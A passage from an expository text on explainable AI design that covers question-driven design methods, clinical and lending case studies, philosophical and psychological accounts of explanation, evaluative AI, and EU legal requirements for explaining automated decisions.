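The idea of sorting explanations by question was older. Brian Lim and Anind Dey had crowdsourced questions about scenarios involving context-aware systems and sorted them into types such as why, why not, how and what if. They later built a toolkit that automatically generates answers to eight types of question. In an earlier experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, answers to why and why-not questions improved people's understanding of a context-aware system, while answers to what-if and how-to questions added little. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applied the types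 to XAI and proposed choosing among them according to the goal of the explanation.

For their cards, Liao, Gruen and Miller added two types of question that newer methods could answer, "how to be that" and "how to still be this", and three about a system's data, output and performance. They then used the interviews to check the nine categories. The designers came up with 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 124 of them fitted the categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the rest as too specific to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. They grouped the other 24 into five new forms of question, about matters such as how the system will change and what a technical term means.

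The resulting XAI question bank has about 50 questions. The table below gives an example question from each category and the kind of answer Liao and colleagues suggested in their 2021 mapping guide.

| Category | Example | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How large was the training sample? | The data's source, size, coverage and possible biases |
| Output | What kind of output does the system give? | The scope of the output and how to use it in later tasks |
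| Performance | On which cases does it work badly? | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, known strengths and limits |
| How | What is the system's overall logic? | The main features, rules or a decision tree, from a surrogate model if necessary |
| Why | Why did this case get this prediction? | The features that mattered most, a rule that the case fits, or similar cases with the same prediction |
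| Why not | Why didn't it get a different prediction? | The changes needed for the other prediction, or typical cases that received it |
| How to be that | What would have to change to get a different prediction? | Features whose change would alter the prediction, or nearly identical cases with a different outcome |
| How to still be this | How much could change without altering the prediction? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the prediction, or different cases with the same outcome |
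| What if | What would the system predict if this input changed? | The prediction for the changed input |

The guide also names techniques and links to software. For why questions, it lists SHAP and LIME. For the first three categories, it links mostly to templates for documenting a model or its data, because no algorithm can work out from a model where its training data came from.

The question bank is practical because it was built from algorithms, so nearly every question in it has an available answer. But this also makes it a less reliable guide to what people want to know. More than a quarter of the questions from the interviews fell outside its nine categories, even though the designers were mostly discussing the kind of product those categories fit best.

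The designers' priorities need similar caution. They often ranked why and why-not questions at the top and performance at the bottom. What-if and how-to-be-that questions also ranked low, and the designers mentioned only three such questions. But few commercial products offered these explanations at the time, and users may not ask for something they have never seen. One designer did want such an explanation when using LIME on a sales-forecasting tool. LIME could give a garment's boot cut as the reason it wouldn't sell, but the designer then wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better.

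### Four steps from question to design

The question-driven process turns the bank into a working procedure:

1. The team defines what the AI will do and asks users what they would want to know about it. For each question, it also asks why the person wants to know and what a good answer would look like.
2. Designers group similar questions and decide which groups matter most, either by counting or through a team vote that weighs value to users against feasibility. They analyse the users' reasons separately and turn them into requirements for the design.
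3. Designers and engineers use the mapping guide to pick candidate methods for the priority questions.
4. They build a first design, check it against the requirements, preferably with users, and keep revising both the interface and the methods.

The second step separates questions from reasons because people can ask the same thing for different purposes. One doctor may ask why a patient is at high risk in order to choose a treatment, while another may ask because they suspect that the model has made a mistake. The mapping guide would offer both doctors the same list of features, but the first needs risk factors that a doctor can treat, and the second needs evidence about the prediction's reliability.

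A team that can interview only a few people can have them go through the question bank as a checklist. If the system is so new that users struggle to think of questions, a rough prototype or a scenario can help. Early in a project, what the team learns from users may change its choice of model, since it might accept a less accurate model if users need one they can understand.

Liao and colleagues developed the process in workshops with 11 volunteers and then got feedback from ten more practitioners, all at the same large technology company. One data scientist said that everyone talks about LIME and SHAP when they talk about XAI. If that is typical, just having a team consider nine kinds of question may widen its choice of methods.

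### Nine clinicians and 54 questions

In 2020 the company was working with a large hospital on a system that predicts patients' risk of adverse events, such as an unplanned hospital stay. Healthcare staff would use the predictions to decide which patients needed attention. The model was a deep neural network trained mainly on claims to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. It was too complex to interpret directly, so the team needed post-hoc explanation methods.

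The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four from the company and five from the hospital. The first half of each interview covered how participants currently assess and prevent risks. The interviewers then asked them to imagine how an AI system could help, and after that asked what they would want to know about it.

The interviews produced 54 questions and 37 passages about the reasons and expectations behind them. One participant, who had long experience with AI systems, asked 12 questions, while another asked three. She began with the patient ("What are the main risk factors for this person?") and then asked about possible changes in care. When prompted further, she asked about the algorithm and its training data, because she wanted to know when to rely on her own clinical experience instead.

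The team ranked the categories by the number of questions in each and chose four priorities:

| Category | Participants who asked | What the team designed |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 of 9 | A ranked chart of the patient's features, showing how far each raised or lowered the predicted risk |
| How to be that | 6 of 9 | A list of risk factors to reduce |
| Data | 5 of 9 | A pop-up with the training data's source, size, demographics and gaps |
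| Performance | 4 of 9 | The confidence of each prediction, in words and as an error bar |

Six of the nine asked how to lower a patient's risk, which is a counterfactual question. The designers in the earlier interviews had mentioned only three counterfactual questions across all their products. Part of the difference is surely that reducing risk is a clinician's job, but a team that relied on its designers' memories could still have missed this need, the second most common.

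The users' reasons led to five requirements. The design should help clinicians discover things about a patient that aren't obvious, find the most actionable next step, decide whether the patient needs more of their time, judge whether a prediction is reliable, and feel more confident about using the system. The last two can conflict, because an explanation that raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right can lead clinicians to rely on wrong predictions.

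For the "why" questions, the team chose another measure of feature importance over SHAP and LIME because the team could reuse code from an earlier project. For the "how to be that" questions, it chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, which finds the features that would alter the prediction most if changed and estimates the effect of each change.

The first version of the risk-factor list displayed this algorithm's output. The factors included a past visit to the emergency department, which nobody can undo, and mood disorders, with no advice on what to do about them. One participant had already explained the problem in an interview: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." The team compared the list with the requirement for actionable next steps and found that it failed.

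The engineers then stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that nobody could change. Next, the team worked with medical experts to attach resources to common risk factors, so that "pneumonia risk" came with information about the vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" came with links to programmes for quitting. The team had noticed the problem of unchangeable features because it had written down what clinicians wanted the answer for. The invented hospital chart in Dhar and colleagues' framework has the same problem, since its longest bar is a past emergency admission.

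The team's answer to the performance questions is less convincing. Participants had asked, for example, which groups of patients the system might serve worse. The engineers doubted that general statements about such limits would be reliable or useful, so the team showed the model's confidence in each prediction instead. But a model can be confident and wrong about a group that was rare in its training data, so the confidence display may not warn clinicians about the patients the participants were asking about.

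The team made the changes to the list after an internal review. It later collected feedback on the design from the same nine participants, but the company kept the final system and the last round of user research private. Outsiders can therefore see that the process improved the design, but the case provides no evidence on whether clinicians made better decisions.

In the lending example, the team answers "Why was I refused?" with attributions, listing missed payments first, and "What would get me approved?" with counterfactuals. It then chooses which counterfactual to show based on whether the applicant wants to reapply or correct a record.

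### Scenarios, cards and patterns

The interviewers in the hospital case could rely on participants to imagine the system because the participants already predicted and prevented risk in their work. For less familiar systems, Christine Wolf proposed explainability scenarios in 2019, which are short accounts of how people might use a planned system. A team writes them early in development to find out what users would need to understand. *Scenario-Based Requirements Elicitation for User-Centric Explainable AI* applies scenarios to fraud detection, where the experts know their field well but not the AI models they will soon work with. A scenario gives people something concrete to react to but limits them to the situations its writer thought of.

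Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *The AI-DEC*, go further and let users design the explanation. Their cards cover four dimensions:

- content, such as counterfactuals, examples or endorsements by experts
- modality, such as lists, diagrams or plain language
- frequency, such as on request or at a set moment
- direction, which is one-way, two-way or among several people

Sixteen people who used decision-support systems at work tried the cards in sessions of about an hour. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each chose their five most important needs from the question bank, then built an explanation by picking cards from each dimension or inventing their own.

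One radiologist made two versions of an explanation. The version for experts listed alternative possibilities and rankings, and was available on request. The version for trainees used diagrams and plain language to give causes and examples, appeared after every output, and let them ask questions. Both versions meet the same need, so sorting questions by category might not have separated them.

In the lending example, counterfactuals can help both applicants and the loan officers who have to advise them. At one loan officer's workplace, the system makes the decisions, while staff explain them to customers and advise on what to do next. He wanted his design to let him test different inputs and see whether a change would allow a larger loan.

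The cards let people specify timing and interaction, which the mapping guide does not cover. But users can also design explanations that no method can produce. Several workers chose the causation card, for instance, although a model that has learned correlations may contain no information about causes. Most participants praised the cards, but they had only just made their designs and had not used them at work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the cards still need to be compared with other design methods.

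Design patterns record a solution so other teams can reuse it. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) created 12 patterns for clinical decision support. Each pattern includes what the user needs to know, an example screen, and a rationale where the design choice isn't obvious. The researchers first collected 20 pieces of information that an explanation of a diagnosis might contain. They then asked six Dutch paediatricians to rate them, using an invented case of a seven-year-old with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

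In the part of the study about explanations from an AI system, the six paediatricians rated almost every item important. On a scale from 1 to 5, 80% of the median ratings were above 3, and every item got a 5 from at least one person. Seven items got only 4s and 5s, including the evidence for and against the diagnosis, other plausible diagnoses, and how certain the system was. The ratings changed little depending on whether the system agreed with the doctor. All six expected to want less extensive explanations once they knew the system better.

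The pattern for certainty shows why recording the rationale is useful. The designers first expressed certainty as a probability, but found that people could mistake 50% for a random guess, or assume that anything lower meant another diagnosis was more likely. They replaced the probability with five levels in words, which is closer to how a colleague would say that ADHD is their best guess but they aren't quite sure. A team working on loans or legal advice could run into the same problem, and the pattern would let them learn about it in advance.

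The same six paediatricians later rated screens based on the patterns. Every screen received a median rating of at least 4 out of 5 for understandability, but one doctor did not understand the counterfactual screen and another did not understand the table of the system's errors. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues say that such ratings can't establish whether explanations lead to suitable trust or reliance, and that the next step is to measure what people do with a working prototype.

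*Explainable AI Design Cards* (Bryan-Kinns, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one pack. A team uses the cards to work out, in order, what its users need AI for, what they need explained, which strategy to use for each need, and which interface to use for each strategy. The pack draws on the 2020 question bank and adds "manifesto" cards, which encourage a team that is stuck to rethink what explanation means in its setting. The instructions are clear about the order of work but report no trial of the cards.

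### Questions that nobody asks

Asking users what they want to know works only if they can think of the question. Some workers who used the AI-DEC cards expected to struggle with a system whose capabilities they didn't know. In the hospital case, the participant with the most AI experience asked four times as many questions as the participant who asked the fewest. Ranking categories by the number of questions gives more weight to people who already know about AI. Counting how many participants raised each category, as in the table of priorities above, partly corrects this.

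People may also have no reason to ask about something that affects them. A refused applicant would probably never ask whether the lender's formula marks down nearly every 22-year-old. Even a skilled interviewer would miss this pattern by collecting questions only from applicants, so the team also has to interview auditors or check for such patterns itself.

A prompt list gives a design team little help in setting priorities if users can choose everything on it. The paediatricians who saw 20 items wanted nearly all of them. Open questions have a different limitation, because people answer with what comes to mind first. A sensible compromise would be to ask open questions first, then show the list and have people choose a few items from it. The AI-DEC sessions did the second part by limiting participants to five needs.

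Watching people work can also reveal needs that interviews miss. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud while using an AI tool that searches museum collections for similar images. The sessions lasted about 25 minutes, and the researchers did not encourage participants to talk about explanations. Three of the researchers then matched the participants' remarks to the questions in the bank.

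The researchers found 11 questions that the bank lacked. Some were about the search results, such as which museum an image came from. Another was whether the system was learning from the user's actions. Participants also frequently asked who had made the tool. The researchers added a category for the interface too, with questions as basic as what a button does.

Whether those last questions belong in the bank is debatable. Liao, Gruen and Miller did not build it to cover general usability, but Sipos and colleagues reply that a need is real whether or not anyone knows how to meet it. The distinction probably matters little to a design team, because a user who doesn't know what a button does won't get as far as asking how the model works.

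The study also showed that the bank is hard to apply. The researchers often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They needed long discussions to tell such questions apart, so they wrote a definition for every question in the bank. Without those definitions, a product team could easily sort the same interviews in different ways and end up with different priorities.

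Some questions are missing because the bank and the mapping guide cover only models that give a user a prediction or recommendation. The same limit appeared in the second trial of the process, a crime analytics project in which users also configured their own models. They asked about the configuration and about what data a model needs, and the nine categories cover neither topic. The categories fit chatbots even less well. Liao and colleagues present the guide as a suggestion that others should extend, and warn that it doesn't cover concerns about the reliability of post-hoc methods.

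Other researchers have adapted the question bank to particular products. Sipos and colleagues describe two projects that took their questions from it: a survey of 20 users of a bird-identification app and a prototype for medical consumers. These projects suggest that the question bank is a convenient place to start, but neither tested the four steps.

Only the hospital team had carried out the whole process. The crime analytics team had completed just the first half, and neither project compared the process with another way of working. The hospital team also had unusual advantages, since it included several XAI researchers and the people who had designed the process joined the project. A simpler approach might have worked nearly as well. If the team had shown the nine clinicians a standard SHAP chart and asked what was wrong with it, someone would probably have pointed out that clinicians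 can do nothing about a past emergency visit.

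## What does research on human reasoning tell a designer?

After collecting users' questions, a team still has to work out what each one means. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" rarely says what outcome they are comparing the refusal with. Philosophers have analysed what such questions leave unsaid, and psychologists have studied how people choose and judge reasons. Their research might also reveal needs that interviews miss, since people don't ask for explanations to correct biases they don't know they have.

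### What a why-question leaves unsaid

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out an influential account of why-questions in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. Every why-question has a topic (the fact that puzzles the person asking), a contrast class (the alternatives that could have been true instead) and a relevance relation (the kind of connection an answer must have to the topic). People usually state only the topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives van Fraassen's example, "Why is this conductor warped?" The person asking may be comparing it with a straight conductor or with the same conductor at an earlier time, and may want to know what bent it or what purpose its shape serves in a power station.

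In the lending example, the topic is the refusal of an applicant who scored 5 when approval takes 8. The answer changes with the contrast the applicant has in mind:

| "Why did you refuse me…" | Score in the comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "…when my colleague, with the same pay and time in the job, got a loan?" | 8 − 0 + 3 = 11 | The colleague has no missed payments. |
| "…when my neighbour, with the same pay and two missed payments, got a loan?" | 8 − 6 + 6 = 8 | The neighbour has been in the same job for six years. |
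| "…when you approved me last year?" | 8 − 0 + 2 = 10 | The applicant has missed two payments since then, which outweighs the extra year in the job. |
| "…instead of offering me a smaller loan?" | None | The formula ignores the size of the loan. |

Van Fraassen requires an answer to be true and to favour the topic over the alternatives. "You missed two payments" is true in every row, but it can't explain why the neighbour, who also missed two payments, did better. Whoever chooses a reference case for SHAP therefore chooses the contrast for the reader. No reference case would help with the smaller loan, because that answer depends on the lender's policy.

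The relevance relation can vary even when the comparison is fixed. An applicant who mentions the colleague may want to know what lowered the score (the missed payments took off six points) or why the rule exists (the lender uses missed payments to predict default). Someone who wants to contest the rule needs the second answer, which feature attribution can't supply.

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. A defender can reply that current science rules out astral influence, but then the distinction between good and bad explanations depends mostly on science.

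A loan applicant who suspects that the lender dislikes their neighbourhood might accept an explanation that cites their address, even though the lender's model doesn't use addresses. Designers can use the reader's interests to choose which question to answer, but the answer still has to be faithful to the model.

### What people expect from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps everyone else. Four findings from the survey have shaped much of the later work on explanation design.

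Explanations are contrastive, as van Fraassen's account suggests. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. A designer should therefore find out which alternative the user has in mind. The lender's website could let applicants choose among the comparisons in the table above. Where asking isn't practical, Miller suggests inferring the alternative from what would seem abnormal to the user.

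Knowing the contrast also shortens the answer. An explanation of why a program labelled an image as a beetle instead of a spider only has to mention that the animal has six legs. A complete explanation of the label would also have to cover the animal's eyes, wings and lack of a stinger.

People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They usually pick one or two causes from a very large number, with some bias in which ones they pick. An explanation for an applicant should therefore be short, and the team should decide deliberately how to select the causes it includes. Two missed payments stand out against an average of 0.5, so most people would pick them and leave out time in the job. Selecting what stands out is reasonable for this applicant, but it would hide the formula's effect on young applicants from an auditor.

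People find causes more satisfying than probabilities as explanations. "People with two missed payments default more often" is a weak answer unless a cause comes with it. "Your missed payments took six points off your score, and you were three points short" is better. Designers should therefore give reasons as causes and use probabilities only to show how far to rely on the output. These causal statements should be about the score, since the formula can't show whether missed payments cause defaults.

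In machine learning, a statistical generalisation can also be the cause of a program's behaviour. In a dialogue Miller invented, a person asks a program how it knows that spiders have eight legs. The program replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider".

Finally, explanations are social. People adapt an explanation to what they think the listener already believes, and the listener can reply. In Miller's dialogue, the person goes on to ask why the animal isn't an octopus and learns that the program only classifies arthropods, which few designers would have included in a standard explanation. A system should therefore let people ask follow-up questions and keep track of what it has already told them. Follow-up questions are easier to offer in a chatbot, but a refusal letter can also allow them by naming someone to call.

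Miller concludes that listing causes is not the same as explaining. A SHAP chart shows how much each input contributed to a model's output, but the reader has to decide what to compare that output with and which inputs matter.

Miller's survey leaves out non-causal explanations, which Kasirzadeh (2021) tries to cover in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*. In the paper's example, a hiring algorithm rejects Nora, a competent candidate. Part of the reason may be the system's design. Its developers may have trained it to favour people who are unlikely to quit, described candidates only by things they could measure, or used data on applicants under 24. A list of Nora's features would show none of this. The lender's applicant could likewise ask why the formula counts years in the current job at all.

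Kasirzadeh also argues that social and ethical values affect whether an explanation is good. If the system rejected Nora because she is a woman, saying so would be true and easy to understand, but Kasirzadeh would not call it a good explanation. It seems better to call the decision bad, since the explanation would serve Nora well by giving her strong grounds to contest the rejection.

### Matching explanations to errors in reasoning

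Miller's findings describe what people expect, which may differ from what they need to reason well. In 2019, Wang, Yang, Abdul and Lim published a framework that covers good reasoning and typical errors. *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, a short guide for developers, sets out three steps. A team studies how its users need to reason and which biases are likely to affect them, finds explanations that support the reasoning or counter the biases, and combines these in an interface.

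People who reason by analogy can use similar cases, and people who reason from general rules can use the conditions under which the output changes. A user looking for the cause of an output can use "why not" and "how to" explanations, which narrow down the possibilities.

The errors come mainly from fast, intuitive thinking. Availability bias can affect people who don't know how often an outcome occurs. Suppose a disease affects 10 in every 1,000 patients, and a pattern of symptoms appears in 9 of those 10 but also in 99 of the other 990. A doctor who has just treated a case of the disease may think of it at once when the pattern appears. But only 9 of the 108 patients with the pattern, about 8%, have the disease.

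Lim and colleagues recommend that systems support three kinds of probability. Here the prior probability is 1% (how common the disease is), the conditional probability is 90% (how often patients with the disease show the pattern), and the posterior probability is 8% (how likely the disease is, given the pattern). Probabilities may be unsatisfying as reasons, but a doctor who never sees the 1% could easily mistake the 90% for the patient's chance of having the disease.

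Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that supports an idea they already hold. The framework suggests countering it with prior probabilities or with attributions for the inputs. Attributions might draw a doctor's attention to a symptom that doesn't fit their diagnosis. They could also make the bias worse, because a doctor who shares the model's wrong diagnosis would see a ranked list of reasons for it.

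Wang and colleagues applied the framework to a diagnosis tool for intensive care and ran a co-design exercise with clinicians. The tool shows the patient's readings over time, the predicted risk of several conditions, the contribution of each vital sign, and rules that indicate what each prediction depends on. In one example, a clinician could see that the model predicts shock because of low oxygen saturation and low blood pressure. Showing several conditions together may keep a clinician from settling on one too early. A co-design exercise can reveal what clinicians find missing or confusing, but finding out whether the tool reduces errors would require comparing their diagnoses with and without it.

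The links in the framework are also less certain than the arrows in its diagram may suggest. The researchers reviewed the literature and argued for each link between a bias and a remedy, so each link is a hypothesis that a team still needs to test. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always reason as designers expect. In earlier studies, some users who wanted to know how a mobile app would behave in a new situation asked for a "what if" explanation, while others tried the situation out and then read the "why" explanation.

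### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A more radical way to reduce bias is to stop telling people what the system recommends. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller argues that most explainable systems resemble Bluster. Even a counterfactual explanation only shows why the system didn't recommend another option, not why that option might be right.

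Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, follows Prudence. Its main example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights the three most plausible of seven diagnoses without indicating which is the most likely, and the doctor chooses one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the supporting evidence includes the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against the diagnosis. The doctor can then examine the other two in the same way before deciding.

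The proposal draws on research into how experts make decisions. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Miller therefore warns against treating intuition only as a source of bias. In one study of gastroenterology diagnosis, intuition did significantly better than formal hypothesis testing. Miller's warning usefully corrects Wang and colleagues' framework, because a screen that forces experts to reason slowly about everything could make some of them worse at their jobs.

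*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) generates the evidence using Weight of Evidence, which compares how probable a finding is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In the disease example, the pattern appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others, so it is nine times as likely in patients with the disease and counts as evidence for it. But the patient's chance of having the disease is still only 8%, so the screen should also show how common the disease is. In the paper's experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this approach than with recommendations, although they under-used the system's help slightly more often. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working version for skin cancer images.

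Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions when a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. A loan officer with a difficult case might fit that description. If the officer considered approving the loan, the system could show three years of steady employment as evidence for approval and two missed payments as evidence against it. The approach doesn't suit a lender that scores thousands of people automatically. It also offers little to a refused applicant, who wants to know the reasons for a decision someone else has already made.

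The main practical risk is that people may not make the effort to weigh evidence. Miller concedes that those who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, just three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but the audience only had to imagine doing the extra work.

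### Explaining in the user's own terms

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, take a different approach, which they call MIND-X. They build explanations from the ideas people already use to judge something themselves. These ideas form a mental model of the task, such as spotting a fake product review, and not of the AI system. The procedure has six steps:

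1. **Define the AI model.** The team used ChatGPT to classify reviews as real or fake.
2. **Find out how users think about the task.** Ten people judged reviews while thinking aloud. They tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned good and bad points, and to distrust long descriptions, sales talk, contradictions and studio photographs.
3. **Generate an explanation from these ideas.** A prompt told ChatGPT to classify a review, then to name at least two or three cues, say how people interpret each, and explain how it affected the classification.
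4. **Set goals.** The team chose understandability, satisfaction, trust, low mental effort, help with decisions, and persuasiveness.
5. **Tailor the explanation.** A second prompt asked ChatGPT to rewrite the result in simple, convincing language for a shopper in a hurry. ChatGPT received only the first explanation at this step and not the review itself.
6. **Evaluate it with people.**

One review described the same product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. The explanation described this as a contradiction and mentioned the review's repetitive praise and awkward grammar. The comparison explanation used feature attribution to highlight individual words in the review.

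For the evaluation, 166 online shoppers compared the two kinds of explanation for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), the averages for the six ratings ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. These are large differences, though the ratings probably don't measure separate things. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so participants seem to have formed one overall impression. They also had to spend at least two minutes on each review, longer than a shopper in a hurry would.

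The study shows that people liked the written explanations, but it doesn't show that the interviews improved them. ChatGPT might have produced equally popular explanations without the list of cues, but the team didn't test that version. The highlighted words also came from a different classifier, so the comparison changed the model as well as the explanation.

A more serious limitation is that ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not show whether an explanation would help participants notice a mistake. The team also did not check whether the explanations were faithful. They prompted ChatGPT for reasons that matched how people think, whether or not those reasons had produced the classification.

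Some of the cues may also be wrong. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, then learned that they often weren't. An explanation that cites polished language could strengthen a shopper's mistaken belief.

Naveed and colleagues argue that a good explanation must account for both the system's actual reasoning and the evidence in the review, and that researchers should test both. But their own study measured only readers' impressions of the explanations.

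### Does a human-like explanation help people judge a machine?

A designer can reasonably start with how people explain things to each other. Miller's survey cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human traits to artificial agents, and so expect them to explain themselves as people do. An explanation in a familiar form is also easier to understand, and readers need to understand an explanation before they can use it to check anything.

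An explanation can have every feature that people expect and still be false. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone with two missed payments, but most applicants believe that lenders care mainly about income. A team that built explanations from applicants' beliefs might write, "We refused you because your income is lower than that of people we approve." This explanation is contrastive, short and causal, and it fits what the reader already believes, but income played no part in the refusal.

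In the survey, Miller says that truth matters in explanation, but also that a less likely, more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the goal is to gain someone's trust. The person receiving the explanation has a different goal, which is to understand the decision. A lender has an interest in explanations that stop people complaining, so a design team shouldn't treat persuasiveness as a measure of quality. Van Fraassen made a related point about science in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*. Explanatory power can be a reason to use a theory, but it doesn't make the theory more likely to be true.

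Machines can also go wrong in ways that human-like explanations tend to hide. Cheon and colleagues, for example, describe an applicant who could get a loan only by earning less. No sensible loan officer would reason that way, so an explanation based on ordinary reasoning would probably leave this out, although a developer or auditor would need to know about it.

Miller's later paper distinguishes a doctor's judgement of what is wrong with the patient from their judgement of whether the tool's reasoning is sound. Research on human reasoning helps more with the diagnosis, since doctors weighed evidence long before they had AI. Evaluative AI supports diagnosis well, but it still depends on the tool's evidence. If the tool wrongly registers a lesion as asymmetric, Prudence will present false evidence against the correct diagnosis. The doctor also needs to know how often the tool makes such errors,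 and on which kinds of skin.

Users' preferences are a poor guide to designing explanations. In experiments Miller cites, the designs that best reduced blind acceptance of AI advice were the ones participants liked least. A better test of an explanation would include cases the system gets wrong. For MIND-X, that would mean showing shoppers some genuine reviews that ChatGPT had labelled as fake, along with its fluent reasons, and counting how many shoppers disagreed.

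## What do laws and official guidance require of an explanation?

The law can determine who must receive an explanation, what it must contain and when it is due. If a lender refuses an applicant because of missed payments but gives low income as the reason, it misleads the applicant and may be breaking the law. The law usually leaves the explanation method, wording and layout to the lender. Official guidance and technical standards cover those choices in more detail, but few are binding.

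### A refusal over €10 a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of an individual decision, because the GDPR mentions such an explanation only in its preamble.

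In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of how automated decisions about them were made. The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (full judgment on BAILII), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her as not creditworthy.

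An expert for the Austrian court thought CK should get far more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also thought Dun & Bradstreet should list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet that standard, and companies must explain even complicated systems. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press summary of the ruling, suggests telling people how much a change in their data would have altered the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, similar to what Wachter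 and colleagues proposed in 2017.

The words "actually applied" matter most to a design team because they make faithfulness a legal requirement. A surrogate model that usually agrees with the real one could produce a clear letter describing a procedure that was not used for this applicant. But the ruling does not specify which counterfactual to give, or require one that describes a change the applicant could make. "One missed payment fewer" might therefore be enough, since the Court's main concern was that people should be able to contest decisions.

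Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that believes this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. A lender therefore needs a plain explanation for the applicant and a technical record that an authority could compare with it. The comparison matters because an applicant who receives only a counterfactual can't tell whether the model behaves that way.

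These rights depend on how much of the decision is automated. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by buying its scores from an agency. However, Article 22 doesn't apply if a loan officer genuinely weighs each application.

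The GDPR may soon change, though probably not much on this point. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would have rewritten Article 22. A compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament. The law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that the existing rules remain fully in force until a final text replaces them.

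### One article for the lender, another for the applicant

The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 13 requires the developer of a scoring model (the "provider") to make it transparent enough for a lender that uses it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. A loan officer might learn from them that the model is unreliable for people with short credit histories, which a chart of how each factor affected one applicant's score would not show.

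Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles people to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, this applies even when a human makes the final decision, so it can help a loan applicant who falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a loan officer makes that decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

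In July 2026, lawmakers postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 13, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For credit assessment, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, shows that the general start date is still 2 August 2026. Formally, applicants therefore already have the right to an explanation under Article 86.

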